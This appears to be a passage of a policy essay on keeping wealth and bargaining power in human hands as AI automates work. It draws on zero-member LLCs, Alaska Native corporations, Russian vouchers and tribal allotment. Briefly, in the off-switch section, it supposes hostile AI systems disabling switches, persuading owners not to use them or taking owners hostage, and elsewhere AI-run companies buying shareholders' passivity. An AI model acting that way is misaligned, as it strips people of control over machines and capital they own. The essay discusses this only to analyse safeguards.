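The legal scholar Shawn Bayern raised this possibility in 2014. Bitcoin had made it easier for software to hold and spend money without a bank, and Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that such software could operate through a limited liability company (LLC) with no members. LLCs are a flexible American form of company whose members set most of the rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, lists the steps:

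1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any rights in its software to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns and leaves the LLC without members.

The LLC would then own the system that runs it. It could buy land, sign contracts and sue, but would still have to pay taxes and obey regulations.

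The last step is the controversial one. Matthew Scherer disputes it in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because this would defeat the purpose of the statutes even if their wording seemed to allow it. One widely used model statute dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days, although the founder can arguably override this in the operating agreement.

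Bayern replies that business law has often come to accept structures that once looked like loopholes, such as companies with a single owner. He also describes a way around the objection, in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then resigns from both. Each LLC would satisfy a rule that requires a member, but no person would belong to either. Only one state would need to allow this, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

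Scherer may be right about what a court would do with a company that has no members, but someone would first have to notice the company and challenge it. This is the main practical problem that LoPucki identifies in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). Most American states do not know who controls the companies they charter, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller. A company that expected trouble could also move to another state or country. LoPucki predicted that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime, since nobody can imprison them. That prediction was speculative, but his point about how little states know still holds. Congress passed a law in 2021 to make companies report their real owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

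Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. By contrast, Ohio's *H.B. 469*, as introduced, would bar an AI system from owning property or serving as a director, and would assign any assets associated with the system to the person responsible for it. Missouri's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains similar limits on who can run a company. Such laws would stop AI systems from formally owning or directing companies, but a human director could obey them and still sign whatever an AI system recommended.

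A company like this could keep its wealth out of human hands for a very long time, because it need not die and leave its estate to heirs as a rich person does. The lock-in that protects the farmers' cooperative would also protect this company. Courts might struggle to use ownership law to bring the wealth back, because they normally trace a thing to an owner. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that AI systems that govern themselves and do business independently complicate that approach.

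### Three rules and four organisations

A designer could protect all organisations, so that an AI system would need an organisation's consent before taking anything from it. A narrower rule would give strong protection only to members' claims, such as shares and pension rights, and weak protection to what the organisation owns. A benefit-and-control rule falls between these two, protecting an organisation to the extent that identifiable people benefit from it and can direct it.

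| | Protect all entities | Protect only members' claims | Benefit-and-control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | Strong protection | Members keep their pensions, but AI systems may buy out the fund's shares | Strong if members can replace the trustees, otherwise weaker |
| Family firm | Strong protection | The family keeps its shares, but AI systems may buy out the premises and machines | Strong protection |
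| Charity | Strong protection | Almost none, because nobody owns a share of it | Unclear, because different people benefit and direct |
| AI-run company with passive shareholders | Strong protection | Shareholders keep their shares, but AI systems may buy out the assets | Weak protection |

Protecting all entities is the easiest rule to apply, since an AI system would only have to check whose name is on the register. It would protect pension funds, family firms and charities well. But it would protect AI-run companies equally, and if AI systems gained most of their wealth through such companies, the rule would let them keep that wealth permanently unless a court or legislature intervened.

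A rule that restrains only outsiders would also do little to protect shareholders from whoever runs their company. *Scylla or Charybdis*, a historical essay on corporate governance, describes a trade-off in which the better investors protect their capital from the state, the less they can call on the state to protect it from insiders. If AI systems manage the company, such a rule leaves the shareholders to rely on those systems. The company's consent would also mean very little, because the managers give it.

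Organisations matter only because people do, but protecting only their members' claims would still let an AI system take the assets that give those claims power. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of an electricity company, and an AI system takes the shares and pays their market price of $500 million. The pensioners' claims seem intact because they can still expect the same payments that month, but the fund has lost its votes and any future gains from the shares. A family firm could lose its workshop in the same way and be left with only money in the bank.

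Charities do worst under this rule. A hospice with a $5 million endowment has patients, nurses and donors, but none of them has a right to any part of the money. Existing law has long protected such institutions in their own right. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature tried to take over Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter. Legal History Blog's *Blair on the Dartmouth College Case and Early Corporation Law* (2021) describes how the US Supreme Court stopped the takeover in 1819 by treating the charter as a contract that the Constitution protects. Chief Justice Marshall wrote, in a passage that Yuille quotes, that incorporation lets many people in succession "act as a single individual". A rule that protected only the members' personal property would not have protected the college, because its members had no claim to what it owned.

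The benefit-and-control rule comes closest to the reason for protecting organisations, which is that people use them to live and bargain. It also has support in legal theory. Nesteruk (1990), in *Persons, Property, and the Corporation*, argued that large public companies are neither persons nor property and need a third category, in which an organisation can have duties without automatically having a person's rights. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (2021) proposes varying companies' rights by type, giving more rights to businesses in which many people share control and treating companies that no human controls as a separate case.

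### Where benefit and control are hard to judge

The benefit-and-control rule fits charities poorly because the law deliberately separates benefit from control. Hospice trustees, for example, must not profit from the hospice they direct, and the patients who benefit have no vote. The rule would have to let one group direct an organisation for the good of another. Even then, a charity that funds research into a rare disease may help people who have not been born and so cannot be identified. A designer could instead accept a clear charitable purpose that human trustees can enforce. But an AI company could then put its wealth in a foundation "for the benefit of humanity" and appoint compliant trustees.

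Pension funds raise a milder version of the problem. Their beneficiaries are known by name, but how much control they have varies. Some public funds let members elect part of the board, while many private schemes let them choose only from a menu of investments. If these schemes got weak protection, savers would be penalized for a lack of power they did not choose. It seems better to treat control by trustees as enough, provided that the trustees have a legal duty to the members and that people can sue or replace them.

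The hardest line to draw is between an AI-run company and an ordinary public company, since most small shareholders never vote. In an Oxford law blog post, Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. If 10,000 people must all agree to dismiss an AI manager, they will never do it.

One answer is to consider what shareholders could do rather than what they usually do. An ordinary majority of shareholders can replace the board of most public companies, even if they rarely try. Bayern's 10,000 members cannot, and neither can investors whose shares carry no votes. A designer could ask whether identifiable people could, by majority vote, replace whoever runs the organisation within a year and without the managers' agreement. But this power can become unusable if only the AI managers understand the business well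 enough to run it, because dismissing them might ruin the company. Checking the voting rules in the company's documents would not reveal this problem.

The rule can also be manipulated. An AI-run company could give a thousand people a small income and a vote in return for leaving it alone. A family firm could accidentally fail to qualify because a foreign holding company owns it and the register does not show who owns the holding company. States often do not know who controls a company, so organisations would probably have to prove that they qualify, which would be harder for small firms and churches than for a large company with lawyers.

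If an AI-run company that fails the test gets only weak protection, a rival AI system could take its data centres, and the passive shareholders, who may include the couple with the shop, would bear any loss. So the benefit-and-control rule should probably still protect members' claims and require payment whenever an AI system takes a company's assets. It would also be sensible to let only courts and public authorities take assets from such companies, because otherwise the wealth might just move from one AI-run company to another.

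The rule has another weakness that better records would not fix. A company worth $1 trillion with a single controlling founder would easily qualify for protection, since an identifiable person benefits from it and directs it. Other critics of strong protection, such as Hale, would object that this protects one person's power over many people. A designer who shared that worry could cap the protection for very large organisations, though this might expose the only companies big enough to resist an AI developer.

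### The Alaska Native corporations

The United States tried something close to these ideas in Alaska. After companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, they wanted to build a pipeline across land that Alaska Natives had never sold or surrendered by treaty. Alaska Natives therefore had something powerful outsiders needed, and they negotiated together through a new statewide federation. Congress passed the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act in December 1971.

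The Act extinguished the Natives' land claims, along with their aboriginal hunting and fishing rights. In return they received about 44 million acres, roughly an eighth of the state, and $962.5 million, or about $12,000 for each of the roughly 80,000 people who enrolled. Most of the settlement went to corporations instead of individuals or tribal governments. Congress provided for twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations. Natives who lived outside Alaska later formed a thirteenth regional corporation, which received money but no land. A person with at least a quarter Native ancestry who was alive when the Act passed typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation and 100 in a village corporation.

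The shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. As 1991 approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the shares and the land with them. Thomas Berger, a former Canadian judge, held hearings in about 60 villages and heard this fear repeatedly. In *Village Journey* (1985) he recommended that the corporations transfer land to tribal governments. Congress instead amended the Act in 1987 and kept the ban on sales unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. None of the regional corporations has done so. The amendments also let shareholders vote to issue stock to Natives born after 1971, and protected undeveloped land from property taxes and most creditors.

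The economist Steve Colt estimated that the twelve regional corporations lost about $380 million in their business operations between 1973 and 1993, or about 80% of the cash they started with. Bering Straits Native Corporation filed for bankruptcy protection in 1986. Several others recovered partly because a temporary tax rule let them sell their losses to profitable companies that wanted the deductions. The corporations' own managers had lost the Natives' money, often in industries they did not know, so a rule against taking property without consent would not have protected it.

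The land did much better than the cash, and it gave the corporations bargaining power. NANA, the regional corporation in the north-west, owned the land at Red Dog, one of the world's largest zinc deposits. In 1982 it agreed to let a Canadian company mine there. NANA's share of the net proceeds started at 25% after the company recovered its investment, and it rises in steps to 50%. The agreement also gave NANA shareholders preference for jobs and set up a committee of local hunters, whose advice can stop the mine's trucks while caribou cross the road. A court that awarded NANA the market price of the land would probably not have ordered any of these terms.

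The developers of the proposed Pebble copper and gold mine wanted to build a road across land owned by Pedro Bay Corporation, a small village corporation. Its shareholders voted instead to sell conservation easements on about 44,000 acres for roughly $20 million. The easements forbid development on that land, which closed off the developers' preferred route. If individual shareholders had owned the land in separate plots, the developers could have tried to buy a path through it one plot at a time.

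Shareholders have complained that they see too little of the benefit. In 2009 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee examined a group of large Native corporations with federal contracts and calculated that dividends, scholarships and other benefits averaged about $615 per shareholder per year. Payments vary widely between corporations. Cook Inlet Region paid a typical shareholder $50,000 in 2000 after a successful investment in mobile phones, while others have paid very small dividends for years. Sealaska, in the south-east, lost $35 million in 2013, partly on construction projects far from Alaska. Some of its shareholders campaigned for term limits and against a voting system that helps sitting directors stay in office by letting the board distribute the votes of people who return an open proxy.

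Younger Natives had a different complaint: the Act gave nothing to those born after it passed unless they inherited shares. Arctic Slope Regional Corporation opened its rolls to them and grew from about 3,700 shareholders to about 14,000. If everyone holds the same number of shares, each original shareholder now gets about a quarter as much from the same total dividend. Other corporations have kept their rolls closed, which leaves many adults in their regions without a vote on land their grandparents hunted.

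Owning land through a corporation also did not give Native communities the power to govern it. The villages of Venetie and Arctic Village chose to take full title to 1.8 million acres in place of the Act's other benefits, and later transferred the land to their tribal government. That government tried to tax a contractor building a school there, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that the land was no longer "Indian country", so the tribe could not impose the tax.

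If AI systems had to protect only members' claims, they could take the Red Dog deposit for its market price, and NANA's shareholders would still have their shares. Protecting all entities would prevent this, but it would give the same protection to a company that no person ran. The benefit-and-control rule would protect NANA because its shareholders elect the board and receive the benefits. The rule would be harder to apply to a corporation that excludes most of the young people in its region, or one whose directors can use open proxies to keep their seats.

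Congress also protected a corporation's undeveloped land far more firmly than its cash and businesses, a distinction that all three rules leave out. A designer could likewise give the strongest protection to assets that a group could not buy back, such as land, mineral rights and controlling stakes. The corporations' cash would still be at risk, though cash was also what their own managers lost most easily.

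## Spreading ownership and limiting sale

Alaska Natives had land worth protecting because Congress had given them shares in the corporations that owned it. Most people have received no such grant, and even perfect protection would secure only the little they already own. People who own something can also lose it by selling. A ban on sale would prevent that loss but would also stop them from spending their wealth while they refuse a bad offer.

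### How wealth is divided

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share in Federal Reserve figures going back to 1989. The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

Mint's *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich* reports that total household wealth was nearly $186 trillion and that the bottom half averaged about $63,000 per household. If every household had an equal share of this wealth, each would have about $1.36 million, slightly more than the $1.2 million it would need to spend $4,000 a month from a 4% return. The country therefore has roughly enough wealth for every household to refuse work indefinitely, though this calculation is generous because it includes homes, which pay their owners no cash. The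 average household in the bottom half has about a twentieth of what it would need.

Shares are even more concentrated. The top 1% own about 51% of corporate shares and mutual funds. For the bottom half, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* gives 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, while Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn* reports 0.6% in the second. The difference more likely reflects a revision than poorer households selling nearly half their shares in three months, since the Federal Reserve surveys households only every three years and estimates the quarters in between, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The bottom half's holdings came to about $370 billion, according to wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich*, or roughly $5,400 per household. These accounts count workplace pensions separately, so some households have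 a larger indirect stake than this suggests.

Wealth is divided about as unequally worldwide. The World Inequality Lab, a research group in Paris, estimates in its *World Inequality Report 2026* that the richest 10% of adults own about three quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own about 2%.

### Why full automation could widen the gap

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy where machines can do all the work.

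Their reason is that labour and capital have so far needed each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate more capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise. Capital's share of income in developed countries has therefore mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. If robots could use the hammers, extra capital would stay useful no matter how much there was. Capital's share of income would rise towards 100%, and the distribution of income would come to resemble that of wealth.

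Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The American coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably above 0.9 for shares, which they expect to gain more from automation than other wealth. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

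Inequality could then keep growing, because no fall in returns would slow the growth of the largest fortunes. If a rich family's wealth grows by 20% a year and a poorer family's by 15%, the ratio between them doubles about every 16 years. The rich can expect better returns partly because they can buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines for underused workers to operate.

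Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is among the capital least likely to gain from automation, since it produces neither robots nor energy and billionaires won't want it. If they are right, the personal-only rule strongly protects the part of a poor household's wealth that will matter least. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth to protect.

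A commenter on the essay objected that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, would probably end up owning the capital. This is a serious objection about who will own the future economy, but households in the bottom half see their share shrink in either case. They have more reason to hope that people keep preferring some human services, or that machines cannot do a few essential jobs. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income might then rise, though they expect full automation eventually.

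Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country. They want governments to redistribute capital itself as well as the income from it, so that economic power stays widely spread. Whether AI systems may help collect such a tax depends on the exception for lawful general taxes. International coordination would be hard, but without it investors could shift capital to low-tax countries, and higher returns would let them do so faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, and capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year.

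### Five degrees of control

In June 2026, Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compared ways to share the income of an economy run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work. Both work at Epoch AI, a research organisation. They rank the schemes by how much control each gives people over the capital that pays them:

1. Under philanthropy, the owners of the robots give money away because they choose to, and everyone else controls nothing.
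2. A universal basic income pays everyone cash. People influence the capital only by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate companies.
3. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. It can vote on company policy and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad.
4. Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own, so that they can vote and receive dividends without going through the state.
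5. The last scheme gives each person machines or buildings, along with a device that lets the owner direct them, shut them down or even destroy them.

The order is approximate. Citizens might have more influence over companies through a democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively than as millions of individual shareholders who never voted. The fourth scheme would also give people much less control than intended if its shares carried no votes.

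Alaska and Norway already have sovereign wealth funds. Norway's is worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident, and helps pay for public services. Alaska's fund pays residents an annual dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could vote against the politicians responsible, but they owned no shares in the fund that they could sell or vote. Owners of basic capital would be in a stronger legal position, because a government that wanted their dividends would have to take property from them.

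The fifth scheme works like a strike. Striking workers have bargaining power even if they own none of the factory, because their employer loses what they would have produced. Once robots do the work, a walkout no longer reduces output. Trammell and Ho suggest that people would regain this power if they could switch off some of the robots.

The Nash bargaining solution shows how much the power to switch off machines might be worth. Suppose machines produce 100 a year and the companies that run them do not need people. If talks fail, the companies still have 100 and people have nothing, so people get 0 from the bargain. Now suppose people can switch off machines that produce 40 of the 100. The companies' disagreement payoff falls to 60, and people's share rises to (100 − 60)/2 = 20. Workers who did 40% of the work and could all stop together would get the same share.

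This power would fade quickly unless new machines also had switches. If the number of machines doubled three times and only the original ones had switches, people could stop 5% of production and their share would fall to 2.5%. The original machines would also wear out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI processors lose about 30% of their value a year, so after five years they would be worth about 17% of what they cost.

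Switches also have to work when someone is trying to defeat them. An ordinary share is a recorded claim, so it gives no power over a company that ignores its shareholders. A physical switch might still work against such a company, which makes it one of the few answers to critics who think that AI systems will not honour property at all. But a hostile system could disable the switches, persuade their owners never to use them or take the owners hostage. An owner who shut down a single machine would achieve about as much as a worker who went on strike alone. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version could endanger critical infrastructure. They use it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

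Trammell and Patel also suggest that people might keep political power through their ability to destroy things, even when nobody needs them to produce anything. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus. The commenter who thought AI systems would own the capital replied that such threats endanger people more than they endanger states run by machines, and give those states a reason to control or reduce their populations. Switches on machines threaten only capital, so they avoid the first problem, but a government or company could still find it safer to remove the people who held the switches.

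Trammell and Ho also give a reason people might not need this much control. Nearly every rich country already supports large groups whose labour is worth little to employers, including disabled people and especially the elderly. Rich citizens pay for this partly because they expect punishment if they cheat on their taxes, and each of them helps pay for the courts that punish the others. An arrangement like this could continue after most people stopped working. However, today's pensioners have working voters on their side, and the tax system depends on human officials who could themselves need its help. Trammell and Ho do not consider the arrangement hopeless, but they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee.

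### Programmes that exist and Bostrom's proposal

Existing programmes that give people capital are small. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. These Trump Accounts, as Congress named them, opened for contributions in July 2026. They must hold low-cost funds of mainly American shares, and the money generally stays there until the year the child turns 18. At a return of 7% a year above inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then, which would not cover one month of spending on a budget of $4,000 a month. With about 3.6 million births a year, the government contributes about 0.002% of American household wealth annually.

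Connecticut's programme gives more to fewer people. It invests $3,200 for each child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. They can spend the money between the ages of 18 and 30 on education, retirement savings, or a home or business in the state. Senator Cory Booker has repeatedly introduced a federal bill that would add up to $2,000 a year to an account for each child, depending on family income. At the same 7% return, $2,000 a year would grow to roughly $70,000 over 18 years, a substantial reserve but far less than a permanent income would require.

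In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one company, or a few, develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and institutions everywhere. He compares this with a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory. Open investment would use existing company law, and it would let foreigners gain from AGI even if they had no vote in the country that hosted the company. Other governments might also be less alarmed by the project if their own pension funds held shares.

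Even if everyone were allowed to buy shares, many people could not afford many of them. If the company were worth $2 trillion and the bottom half of Americans sold all their shares to invest the $370 billion in it, they would own about 18% of it, assuming the price did not rise as they bought. They would then own no shares in other companies. Poorer people in most other countries could buy far less.

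Critics have also objected that the proposal would make founders and early investors very rich, including people who may have increased the danger from AI. A defender can reply that these people invested under the existing rules and that governments could still tax them more heavily. Open investment would be compatible with an extra tax bracket for very large gains, though not with rates near 100%. But if most people own few shares, taxes or grants would have to spread much of the benefit, and Bostrom's model would mainly ensure that a public fund had shares to buy.

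### Wealth that its owner cannot sell

If a government gave every household a useful amount of capital, a household in difficulty could still sell it, and some would lose it through bad advice or a weak AI agent, even if property were strongly protected. Trammell and Patel think such a loss could be permanent once wages had disappeared, because a family that had spent its capital could never earn it back. They suggest governments might need to limit how fast people spend their assets. Trammell and Ho mention similar limits on selling basic capital and on borrowing against a basic income. American law already forbids people to pledge their future Social Security payments.

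Trammell and Ho also state the case against such limits. If the state gives people money, they can buy shares, bonds or a family farm, or they can buy no capital and rely on the next payment. A government that instead gives them capital they must keep needs a reason to override their choice, much as it needs a reason to give food stamps instead of cash. One reason is that people may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Another is that each person who sells makes economic power more concentrated, which harms everyone else, and someone deciding whether to sell a few shares has little reason to consider that harm.

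How much leverage a household loses under a limit on sale depends on how much it owns. A household with $100,000 of shares and expenses of $4,000 a month could live for 25 months by selling them. If it could only collect a 4% return, it would receive $4,000 a year, enough to refuse a bad offer for about a month. Borrowing would not help much, because a lender could not seize the shares if the household failed to repay. But a household with $1.2 million could live on the return alone, so it would lose little by being unable to sell. It would even gain some leverage over time, because no buyer could persuade it to give up the asset that lets it refuse bad offers. Limits on sale therefore suit large grants much better than small ones, and existing grants are tiny.

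### Russia's vouchers

Russia ran the largest experiment in giving productive property to everyone. From October 1992, each citizen could pay 25 roubles for a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and about 144 million people did. A holder could exchange the voucher for shares in a state company, put it in an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said that one voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars.

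The government deliberately made the vouchers tradable. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who advised on the programme, explained in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that this let poor families sell them for cash at once and let investors collect enough shares to control managers. Many families needed the money because inflation had just destroyed their savings. The vouchers mostly traded at between $5 and $20. At $20 each, all of them together were worth about $3 billion, although they were the public's claim on large stakes in most of Russian industry.

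By the time the programme ended in June 1994, it had privatised about 15,000 medium and large companies. But the public did not get most of the shares. In about three quarters of the companies, managers and workers had chosen an option that let them buy 51% of the shares cheaply, and the voucher auctions usually offered less than a third. Around 600 investment funds collected roughly a third of all vouchers, and many of these funds later disappeared or paid almost nothing. People who exchanged their vouchers for shares in Gazprom, the gas monopoly, could make very large gains if they kept them.

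Workers might sell their shares even if they knew what they were worth. Suppose a factory has 1,000 shares, each worth $10 while the managers run it honestly. The director offers $4 a share. Once he owns 51%, he can sell the factory's output cheaply to a firm of his own, which would leave the remaining shares worth $2. A worker who expects most of the others to sell does better to accept $4 than to be left with $2. If everyone reasons this way, the director pays about $2,000 for control of a factory worth $10,000. The workers would all be better off if they all refused, but none can bring that about alone.

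Russian managers could make small holdings worthless by moving profits into their own companies, issuing new shares to their friends or changing the share register. In 1994 the Krasnoyarsk aluminium smelter deleted a foreign investor's 20% stake from its records. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova concluded in 2000 that mass privatisation had failed largely because Russia lacked institutions that could control such self-dealing.

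Ownership became highly concentrated. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky (2005) found that by 2003, 22 groups of private owners controlled about 40% of sales in the industries they studied. The vouchers explain only part of this, because the state never gave some stakes to citizens. In 1995 it began to hand stakes in some of its best companies to banks as security for loans that it never repaid. One bank got 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million, and by 2003 the whole company was worth more than $20 billion.

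A ban on selling vouchers would have kept many more people as owners on paper. It would not have helped the workers in the example much, since the director could have enriched himself without buying them out if he already controlled the factory. They needed courts that would reliably stop him. Their shares would then have stayed worth $10 whoever else sold, and no one would have accepted $4 out of fear.

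### The allotment of tribal land

The United States tried a temporary ban on sale a century earlier. The General Allotment Act of 1887, often called the Dawes Act, divided many reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it and the county could not tax it. The owner would then receive full title.

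Tribes had about 138 million acres in 1887 and roughly 50 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. The government acquired or opened to settlers about 60 million acres that it considered surplus after allotment. Tribes often had little choice about giving up this land, and none of it was sold by individual Native owners. Individual owners lost about 27 million more acres after receiving full title.

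Many of them sold because they were poor or in debt. Full title also made the land taxable, and others lost theirs to the county because they could not pay the tax or did not know they owed it. In Oklahoma, local courts appointed guardians for Native children and for adults they declared incompetent. Some of these guardians stole their wards' land and oil royalties, as the 1924 investigation *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians* described.

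Officials also removed the protection early. The Burke Act of 1906 allowed the Secretary of the Interior to give anyone he judged competent full title before the 25 years were over. From 1917 the government issued thousands of titles to people who had not applied for them, often because they had less than half Native ancestry. The same could happen under a standard of consent that depends on an owner's competence, since whoever judges competence can decide that an owner no longer needs protection.

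In 1934 Congress extended the trust indefinitely for the individual plots that remained in it. Their owners kept the land but found it hard to use. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (2020), by Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard, compares satellite images of neighbouring plots that had started out alike. Plots with full title were more likely to have buildings and had roughly a third more cultivated land than plots in trust. An owner who cannot mortgage land has difficulty borrowing to improve it, and every lease needs official approval.

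The study measures land use, not who benefits from it. Settlers bought many of the plots with full title, so the higher output from those plots often went to them rather than to the Native families who had owned the land. A Native family might reasonably have preferred keeping an underused field to having somebody else own a productive one. Officials may also have granted full title sooner for better land, although comparing neighbouring plots removes much of this bias.

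Trust land also splits into smaller and smaller interests as owners die, because heirs usually inherit shares of the whole plot and cannot easily buy one another out. The US Supreme Court described an extreme example in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987). Tract 1305, on a reservation in the Dakotas, had 40 acres, 439 owners and an annual rent of $1,080. Two thirds of the owners received less than $1 a year, and the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering the tract. The land was worth $8,000, so no owner's share was large enough to give them bargaining power.

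The federal government was also an unreliable trustee. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued it for failing to account for the money it held for Native landowners. The government settled for $3.4 billion in 2009 and used part of the money to buy fractional interests from willing sellers and return them to tribes.

### Waiting periods, sale limits and pooled holdings

The 25-year trust protected individual plots fairly well while it lasted. When it ended, many owners were still poor and had no cash for taxes, so the delay had not removed the reasons for selling. A waiting period works best when those reasons are temporary, for example when a buyer has frightened the owner or offers a price that will look far too low in two years. It also has to stop creditors and tax collectors from seizing the asset, or people will lose it without selling it.

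An annual limit on sales is more flexible. Suppose each household has $100,000 in a fund that grows by 8% a year and may withdraw 5% of it annually. Even if the household always withdraws the maximum, the balance grows by about 3% a year and doubles in 23 years. But if the rest of the world's capital also grows by 8% and its owners reinvest everything, the household's share of the total halves about every 14 years. The limit therefore prevents destitution but not relative disempowerment. To keep their share, households would have to reinvest nearly everything, which they could afford only with some other income.

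Pooling shares keeps workers from selling just because they expect others to sell. If the factory's workers put their shares into a trust that could sell only after a majority vote, each would compare $4 for everyone with $10 for everyone, and they would refuse to sell. A fund can also divide its income among heirs without dividing the land. But the Russian voucher funds were also pools, and their investors would have been safer with cash. A pool needs honest accounts and managers whom its members can remove, and members with urgent needs should be able to withdraw some money without breaking up the pool.

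These limits could be voluntary. An owner might instruct every AI system that acts for her to wait 90 days before selling more than a tenth of her shares, and to refuse any request to shorten the delay. This would protect her strongly only if other systems also respected her earlier decision. Voluntary limits would preserve more freedom than a legal ban, but people who were desperate or badly informed would be the least likely to set them up in time. A government giving out new capital could reasonably attach stricter conditions to it than to savings people had earned.

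Neither history closely matches an economy run by AI. Russians who sold their vouchers could still work and vote, and their labour had value to the new owners. People who sold their capital after full automation might have no way to recover, which strengthens the case for limits on sale. The government that made the allotments also wanted tribes to dissolve and settlers to have their land. A government trying to keep its citizens in control would have no reason to declare half of their property surplus, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might have one.

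Limits on selling shares in a fund would also probably waste much less than limits on selling land did. A field produces less if its owner cannot borrow to improve it, but a company can raise money whether or not a particular shareholder is free to sell. A fund can also keep accounts for 439 heirs at almost no cost. However, land lasts, while a data centre full of old processors may be nearly worthless within a decade. People who could never sell their shares would need a fund that was free to replace its investments, and they would have to trust the person or AI system that chose the new ones.
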